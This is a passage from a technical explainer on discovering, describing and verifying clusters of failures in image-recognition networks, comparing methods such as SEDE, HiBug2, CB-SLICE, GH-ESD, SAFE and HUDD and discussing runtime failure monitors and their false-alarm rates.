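| Head pose, realistic | 14.8% | 50.8% | 33.4–66.0% |
| Face landmarks, basic | 56.8% | 74.0% | 60.8–98.0% |

The failure rate was significantly higher under 25 of the 26 rules. But the rates come from simulated pictures, and the head-pose clusters come from photographs of one person, so the rates on real drivers could be quite different.

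Retraining gives some evidence that the rules also describe real failures. After retraining, accuracy on real photographs rose from 80.1% to 86.1% for face landmarks, from 51.7% to 56.2% for head pose with the basic simulator, and from 51.0% to 69.7% for head pose with the realistic simulator. Retraining with the same number of random simulated pictures instead lowered accuracy in the first two cases and raised it by only 4.5 percentage points in the third.

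SEDE's rules can contain many irrelevant limits. PART leaves out any setting that doesn't help to separate failing from correct pictures, and SEDE then adds the lowest and highest values of that setting among the failing pictures as limits. This makes sense when the failing pictures have similar values for the setting, such as heads that all tilt upwards. But if the setting is unrelated to the cluster, 25 random values cover about 92% of its range on average, so the added limits exclude very little. The narrow ranges in a rule are therefore more informative to an engineer than the wide ones.

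The searches are also slow, taking about 80 hours per cluster with the basic simulator and 400 with the realistic one. If the test pictures came from a simulator, their settings are already known, and the SEDE paper recommends learning rules directly from the clusters.

### Fitting boxes to cluster labels

To do this, an engineer labels each failure with its cluster number and trains a decision tree to predict that label from named variables. The clustering can still use VGG-16 features, since only the tree needs named variables.

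Fidelity is the share of inputs that the tree assigns to the same cluster as the clustering algorithm did. The engineer should measure it on inputs held back from training, and separately for each cluster. If one cluster holds 80% of the failures, a tree that puts every failure in that cluster has a fidelity of 80% but doesn't distinguish between clusters. It is more useful to report, for each cluster, what share of the inputs that satisfy the rule belong to the cluster and what share of the cluster's inputs satisfy the rule.

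A tree with perfect fidelity to the clusters can still describe poorly where the network fails. Suppose the driver sits at the centre of a floor plan two metres square, and the network fails when the lamp is within 0.2 metres or between 0.6 and 1 metre away. DBSCAN returns a small disc and a ring. A tree trained only on these failures can separate them perfectly by drawing a small square around the disc and assigning everything outside it to the ring. But if lamp positions are spread evenly over the floor, only 52% of those outside the square lie in the ring. The tree doesn't mark the ring's edges because its training data included no inputs on which the network succeeds.

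Adding the correct inputs as a separate class solves this problem, but the tree then needs many boxes to follow the ring closely, as with the diagonal band. An engineer can limit the number of boxes by plotting fidelity against the number of leaves and stopping where extra leaves add little fidelity.

Low fidelity can also be informative. If no tree of reasonable size reproduces a cluster of covered faces, the recorded variables probably don't include whatever the pictures share, and the engineer should look at the pictures themselves. A tree that reproduces a cluster exactly also reproduces its mistakes, including any mixing of two causes of failure.

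### Letting a language model supply the variables

Ordinary photographs have no simulator settings and few recorded variables. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model that can read images to generate the variables. The model compares pairs of pictures and proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It then gives every picture one tag per attribute, such as "background clutter: high".

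Earlier methods formed clusters first and then had a model caption them. According to Chen and colleagues, those clusters often lack a common theme, and the captions can be confusing, such as "a photo of setup by banana". Tagging first gives every group a description, because each group is a combination of tags, much like a box.

HiBug2 starts its search of these combinations with single tags, drops any with fewer than ten pictures, and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking every combination. A combination counts as an error slice if the network's accuracy on its pictures (or the equivalent measure in other tasks) is at least 20 percentage points below average.

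Each slice is readable, but there are far too many. With three attributes per slice, the method found between 384 and 1,086 slices for three bear classifiers, and between 2,014 and 11,357 for networks that detect objects or estimate people's poses. Many of the slices must overlap, and some probably arose by chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, a slice of ten unrelated pictures has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points lower.

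The slices can still help an engineer judge whether failures come from difficult pictures or from the training data. An engineer can't tell this from a single network's failures. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices across networks and found that 86% were the same among the four object detectors, compared with 31% among the three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors mostly fail on pictures that are inherently difficult, while the classifiers' failures have more to do with their training data. If so, new data would help the classifiers more.

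They also used the slices to choose 500 extra training pictures for one of the bear classifiers. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with these pictures, and to 81.7% with 500 random ones.

### Names from the network's own concepts

A language model's tags describe the picture, but the network may have failed for some other reason. CB-SLICE avoids this problem by using the concept scores the network bases its answer on. For each error, Konforti and colleagues change one concept at a time and measure how much the network's answer changes. They keep the concepts with the largest effect and group the errors by their scores on these, using a Gaussian mixture model instead of density-based clustering. To name a group, they again change one concept at a time and see which changes would move an error out of the group.

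They tested the method on four datasets, each with two known groups of failures. For each known group, they took the discovered group that matched it best and looked at its ten most typical members. The next table shows the average share of these ten that belonged to the known group, for networks that learned concepts and answers together:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
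| Birds on land or water | 83% | 62% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 91% | 86% |
| Sums of two digits | 100% | 50% |

Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE did better probably because it groups only the errors, so correct inputs can't obscure the pattern.

In the bird pictures, the rule "landbird on water" is true of one group of failures but doesn't fully explain them. Most waterbirds in the training set appeared on water, yet the network classified about 80% of the pictures of landbirds on water correctly. In one group that CB-SLICE found, the network had also wrongly scored the landbirds as medium-sized. About 94% of the pictures labelled medium-sized show waterbirds, so the wrong size and the water together led to the wrong answer.

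The names also distinguish failures that need different remedies. In one group of digit pairs, the network read a 3 as a 2, so it needs more varied examples of threes. In another, it recognised both ones but added them wrongly. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, so the network was trained on too few pairs without the colour. Adding more of these should fix the error, but adding more pictures of single ones would not.

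This precision depends on a complete and accurate list of concepts. The explanation also applies only to the concept-based network. An engineer with an ordinary network could train a concept-based one on the same data, but the two might fail for different reasons.

### A score instead of a boundary

Some causes don't break down into separate tags. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't convey that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, therefore use whole sentences as hypotheses. A language model writes some from general knowledge of the task and others from captions of the dataset. A second model, which reads images, looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis fits. The method turns its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score:

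score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's internal scores for the two words. Nobody has to decide how much of a bicycle must be hidden before it counts. If the hypothesis names a real cause, errors should become more common as the score rises. The method takes objects scoring above 0.5, sorts them by score and fits a straight line to the errors in a window that slides along the list. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

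"Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, although many engineers would have assumed distance was a problem. Choosing the steepest window favours false alarms, since errors rise somewhere along most lists by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation and got almost the same overall result.

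To evaluate the method, three researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detectors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 other kinds of failure for another task. Of the ten inputs that best fitted each group the method found, 73% belonged to the right kind of failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2. HiBug2 scored the same with two different language models, so its lower score may be due to the tags themselves.

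The difference in length matters more to a reader. GH-ESD returned 102 sentences, of which 74% were relevant to a known kind of failure, and together they covered 90% of the kinds. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and they covered 71% of the kinds. However, the language model that judged relevance had also written the hypotheses, so it may have favoured its own wording. The researchers had also replaced all other errors in the data with correct answers, which makes the known failures easier to find than in practice.

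### Testing a named cause on new inputs

A name from any of these methods is a guess about the network, and an engineer can test it on inputs that played no part in finding it. The test needs some inputs that have the feature and others that lack it but are otherwise similar. In the headlights example, splitting the photographs by brightness as well reveals the mistake:

| | Headlights on | Headlights off |
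|---|---|---|
| Dark | 90 of 180 fail | 10 of 20 fail |
| Bright | 0 of 20 fail | 0 of 780 fail |

At either level of brightness, the headlights make no difference. Two of the cells contain only 20 photographs, so the engineer should collect perhaps 100 more for each of them. The engineer must choose the new photographs by brightness and headlights alone, because choosing ones that resemble the old failures would bring in whatever else those failures had in common.

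A simulator makes the matching exact, because an engineer can render the same scene twice and change only the feature. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, the network fails on both pictures in 5 pairs, only on the picture with the feature in 35, and only on the picture without it in 5. The failure rate is then 40% with the feature and 10% without it. If the feature had no effect, the 40 pairs with different results would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur less than once in 500,000 tries.

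When a rule has several limits, SEDE's comparison with random pictures shows that the rule as a whole describes a dangerous region, but not which limits matter. To find out, the engineer can generate pictures that violate only one limit at a time and see whether the failure rate falls.

With real photographs, the engineer can add or remove the feature by editing, for example by darkening pictures that the network got right. Editing may itself cause errors, so the engineer should also make an equally large but irrelevant edit to a second set of pictures as a control.

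An engineer needs more pictures to detect a smaller effect. With 50 unpaired pictures in each group, a difference between 40% and 10% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the effect is clear. Reliably detecting a difference between 15% and 10% would take about 680 pictures in each group.

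## Deciding whether a new input falls in a known failure region

An engineer who knows where a network fails can screen unlabelled inputs for likely failures. Before retraining, this helps to pick the new images most worth labelling. In a car, a monitor could compare each camera frame with the known failures and, if the match is close, ignore the network's answer or hand control back to the driver. A false alarm during labelling wastes only a few seconds, but drivers may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them for no reason.

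### Checking a box

A program can check whether an input falls in a box such as "brightness below 0.3 and head turned more than 40°" just by comparing two numbers with their limits, but it needs to know both numbers. A simulator records the head angle, whereas a car would have to estimate it, perhaps with the same network that misreads head poses.

One way around this is to write the rules in terms of values the network already computes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that trains a decision tree on the neuron values in one layer and can check new inputs against the resulting rules while the network is in use. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule for wrong answers consists of seven limits on neuron values. Every training image that satisfied the rule was a failure, which was guaranteed because the tool keeps only leaves with a single outcome.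 On test images, the rule's failure rate was 80% and its error coverage was 30%.

### Checking a density-based cluster

DBSCAN clusters only the points it is given. The version in scikit-learn, the library SAFE uses, has no function for assigning a new point to an existing cluster, so an engineer has to add one. R Documentation's *Density-based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise (DBSCAN)* describes the natural choice, which is to treat a new point like a border point. The new point belongs to a cluster if it is within epsilon of one of the cluster's core points, and otherwise it is noise.

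In the earlier example with eight failures, epsilon is 0.25 and MinPts is 3. A new input at 1.5 is 0.1 from the core point at 1.4, so it belongs to the first cluster. A new input at 1.8 is 0.4 from the nearest core point, so it is noise. If we ran DBSCAN again with 1.8 included, the failure at 1.6 would become a core point and 1.8 would join the cluster. Testing against the original core points is better for a monitor, because the result for one frame doesn't depend on which frames came before.

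A simpler test measures the distance to the cluster's centroid, the average position of its members. It gives wrong answers when the cluster is curved. Suppose a network fails when a lamp is one metre from the driver, anywhere from the far left through straight ahead to the far right. On a floor plan, these failures form a thin semicircle. Its centroid is 0.64 metres in front of the driver, where the network makes no mistakes.

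| New lamp position | Distance to centroid | Distance to nearest failure | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m straight ahead | 0.36 m | 0 m | Wrong |
| 1 m to the far left | 1.19 m | 0 m | Wrong |
| 0.64 m straight ahead | 0 m | 0.36 m | Correct |
| Right next to the driver | 0.64 m | 1 m | Correct |

A centroid test needs a cutoff of at least 1.19 metres to include the lamp on the far left. A disc of that radius covers 4.4 square metres and includes both of the correct positions in the table. The area within 0.1 metres of a failure covers 0.66 square metres and includes neither.

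Assigning an input to the cluster with the nearest centroid can also give the wrong cause of failure. If a second crescent curves the other way and interlocks with the first, one end of each can lie very close to the other's centroid.

scikit-learn's *Inductive Clustering* suggests training a classifier on the cluster labels instead, much like the decision trees described earlier. Its answers stay consistent over time, but it too needs a separate class for inputs outside the clusters.

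### New inputs after UMAP or HDBSCAN

Reducing the dimensions adds a step, because a new input has to go through the same reduction as the old ones. PCA projects the new input onto the stored directions. UMAP calculates positions only for the points it was fitted on, so the software has to estimate where a new one would go, which works well if the new data resembles the old. In umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP*, a classifier that used UMAP coordinates correctly identified 98.4% of new images of digits.

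umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* shows what can happen when the data is different. The developers fitted UMAP to handwritten digits without any twos, then added new digits that included twos. Many of the twos landed on top of other digits. A variant called Parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to place the points, had much the same problem until the developers retrained it on data with twos.

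If an engineer fits UMAP only to failures, the images that the network gets right may differ from the fitted data as much as the twos did. UMAP could place such an image in the middle of a failure cluster, where no cutoff on distance in the UMAP coordinates would exclude it. Checking the distance in the original features as well would be safer.

*Predicting clusters for new points*, in the hdbscan documentation, explains that new data can create, split or merge clusters, so a new point has no definite cluster until HDBSCAN runs again. The software's approximate prediction keeps the old clusters and finds where the new point would fall in the existing hierarchy. In a demonstration with 50 randomly scattered points, it labelled 35 as noise. RAPIDS's *cuml.cluster.hdbscan.approximate predict* notes that clustering all the data again might give different labels. For example, forty new failures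 with a new cause might all be labelled as noise, although clustering again would group them together.

### How SAFE chooses pictures to label

SAFE starts with a pool of unlabelled pictures and selects some for labelling. Attaoui and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Assign each new picture to the cluster with the nearest core point.
2. Set the total number to select, N, to the size of the test set × 0.3 × (1 − accuracy on the test set). The 0.3 is a setting that reflects how much labelling the engineers can afford.
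3. Give each cluster a quota of N × (new pictures assigned to the cluster) / (all new pictures).
4. In each cluster, sort the pictures by distance to their nearest core point and take the closest ones until the quota is full.

N is about 152 for the closed-eye network (4,232 × 0.3 × 0.1197) and 474 for the head-pose network. The worked example in the SAFE study describes SAFE picking 154 of 4,103 head-pose pictures. These are probably the closed-eye figures, given by mistake, because 154 is close to 152 and Fahmy and colleagues list 4,103 as the number of new closed-eye pictures. The example also gives the closed-eye figure for accuracy by mistake.

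SAFE's first step has no distance cutoff, so it assigns every picture to the cluster with the nearest core point, even a picture unlike any known failure. That picture also increases the cluster's quota, and only the ranking in the last step can exclude it. Attaoui and colleagues expect such pictures to be too far away to be selected, but this holds only if the cluster has enough closer pictures to fill its quota.

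Suppose the known failures are 80 dark faces and 20 well-lit faces covered by a hand. The pool of 1,000 new pictures has 100 dark faces, 10 well-lit faces covered by a hand and 890 ordinary well-lit faces, which are closer to the hand cluster than to the dark one. If N is 50, SAFE's quotas are 5 for the dark cluster and 45 for the hand cluster. Even with a perfect ranking, 35 of the 50 selected pictures are ordinary faces.

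HUDD also has no cutoff, but it sets each cluster's quota by that cluster's share of the known failures, so it would select 40 dark faces and 10 covered ones. If a cluster's quota is full, HUDD assigns any remaining pictures to the next-nearest cluster with room, which may be a poor match.

Pictures selected in either way are unsuitable for estimating accuracy because, if the selection works, the network will do worse on them than on ordinary pictures. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* treats estimating accuracy and guiding retraining as separate goals.

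### Accuracy after retraining

The engineers label the selected pictures, add them to the original training set and continue training the network. HUDD duplicates pictures from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so rare causes get equal weight.

The researchers compared both tools with two baselines. The first adds a random selection of new pictures. The second labels a random selection, keeps only the pictures that the network gets wrong, and copies them until there are as many as HUDD uses. The table shows accuracy on the test set, with each method run ten times:

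| Network | Original | SAFE | HUDD | Random choice | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 96.74% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 95.77% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 96.29% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 91.65% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 69.58% | 68.13% | 66.30% | 66.73% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 79.17% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 72.02% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.47% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 92.63% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.14% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 96.63% |

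SAFE raised accuracy by 0.79 to 34.18 percentage points, and HUDD raised it by 0.28 to 30.24. Accuracy changed by −0.15 to 28.84 points with random choice and by −0.18 to 27.03 with known failures. The baseline figures come from Fahmy and colleagues, and two of them differ in the SAFE study.

SAFE did best on every network, but random choice achieved most of that gain on four of the six. For eyeglasses, random choice gained 12.55 points and SAFE gained 13.02. For head pose and face landmarks, the new pictures showed two faces that were missing from the training set, so almost any of them might have helped. SAFE's selection made more difference for closed eyes, where it gained almost twice as much as random choice, and for gaze, where both baselines slightly lowered accuracy.

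For head pose, the known-failures baseline found an average of only 13 failures among 481 random pictures and copied them to make 697. Accuracy still rose by almost 23 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from further training alone. Neither study tested this by retraining without new pictures.

Those 13 failures also cast doubt on the formula for N, which assumes that the network fails as often on new pictures as on the test set. The network failed on 56% of the head-pose test set but on less than 3% of these pictures. At that rate, HUDD's whole pool of 4,700 new head-pose pictures would contain about 124 failures, so the network would already have been right on most of the 481 pictures HUDD selected.

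Finding more failures may not be the best goal. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compares ways of choosing training images for object detectors. In one comparison, a method that picked rare images collected more true errors, but the number of errors alone did not explain how well the detectors performed after retraining.

SAFE beat HUDD by 0.10 to 3.94 percentage points on the six networks. The smallest difference, 97.14% against 97.04% on the eyeglasses network, is about 5 of the 5,276 test pictures and was the only one that was not statistically significant.

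Attaoui and colleagues attribute SAFE's lead to cluster shape, saying that HUDD selects pictures by their distance to a cluster's centroid. But Fahmy and colleagues write that HUDD assigns each picture to the cluster containing the nearest failing picture, which follows a curved cluster just as well. The tools also differ in their features and quotas. SAFE had its largest lead on face landmarks, where it used 659 labelled pictures and HUDD used 502. For eyeglasses, SAFE typically found 2 clusters and HUDD found 14, yet the results were almost the same. SAFE's lead is therefore weak evidence that following a cluster's shape improves retraining.

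### False alarms

Clusters built only from failures can have many correct inputs in and around them, as with the daylight images described earlier. A monitor that raises an alarm near every known failure will also raise false alarms on some of these correct inputs. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct inputs that set off an alarm.

Suppose a network fails on 300 of 10,000 images, and a monitor raises an alarm for 240 of the failures and 970 of the 9,700 images the network gets right. The false-alarm rate is 10%, but 80% of the alarms are false because failures are rare. A stricter cutoff might catch 180 failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then 97 of the 277 alarms, or 35%, would be false.

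To choose the cutoff, an engineer can measure each correct image's distance to the nearest core point and pick the distance that only 1% of them fall below. The engineer then needs to check the false-alarm rate on images not used for clustering or choosing the cutoff. This takes many images, even if none of them sets off an alarm. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that checks a driving system's output over time to detect failures, such as a nearby pedestrian vanishing from the output without having left the scene. It caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

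A monitor can also learn from correct and failing inputs together. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group driving conditions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. The monitor turns each datacloud into a readable rule and records its failure rate with a margin of error. If the network failed on 20 of 400 images in a datacloud, for instance, the rate would be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. A new input's degree of membership is

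1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is its distance from the datacloud's centre and σ measures the datacloud's spread. Because this depends on the distance to a centre, a crescent of risky conditions would need several dataclouds. Salvi and colleagues report that their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) clusters the training data and draws a box around each cluster in the network's internal features. The method is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, so it could miss a known type of failure that looks like the training data.

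Simple threshold rules can monitor AI agents too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested rules based on how often a coding agent loops. With a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of alarms were correct. But most of the agent's runs probably failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would also have been right most of the time.

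A measured false-alarm rate can go out of date when conditions change or engineers retrain the network. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting its threshold, but only after successful runs. Its false-alarm rate was usually 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. When the researchers also let it learn from failed runs in one set of tests, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of failures it caught fell from 94% to 29%.

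An accurate alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. *RESCUE* (2026) compared the cost of acting on robot monitors' alarms with the cost of never intervening. No monitor clearly lowered the cost for controllers that worked well, but one type of monitor lowered it in three of six tests on weakened controllers, which failed more often.
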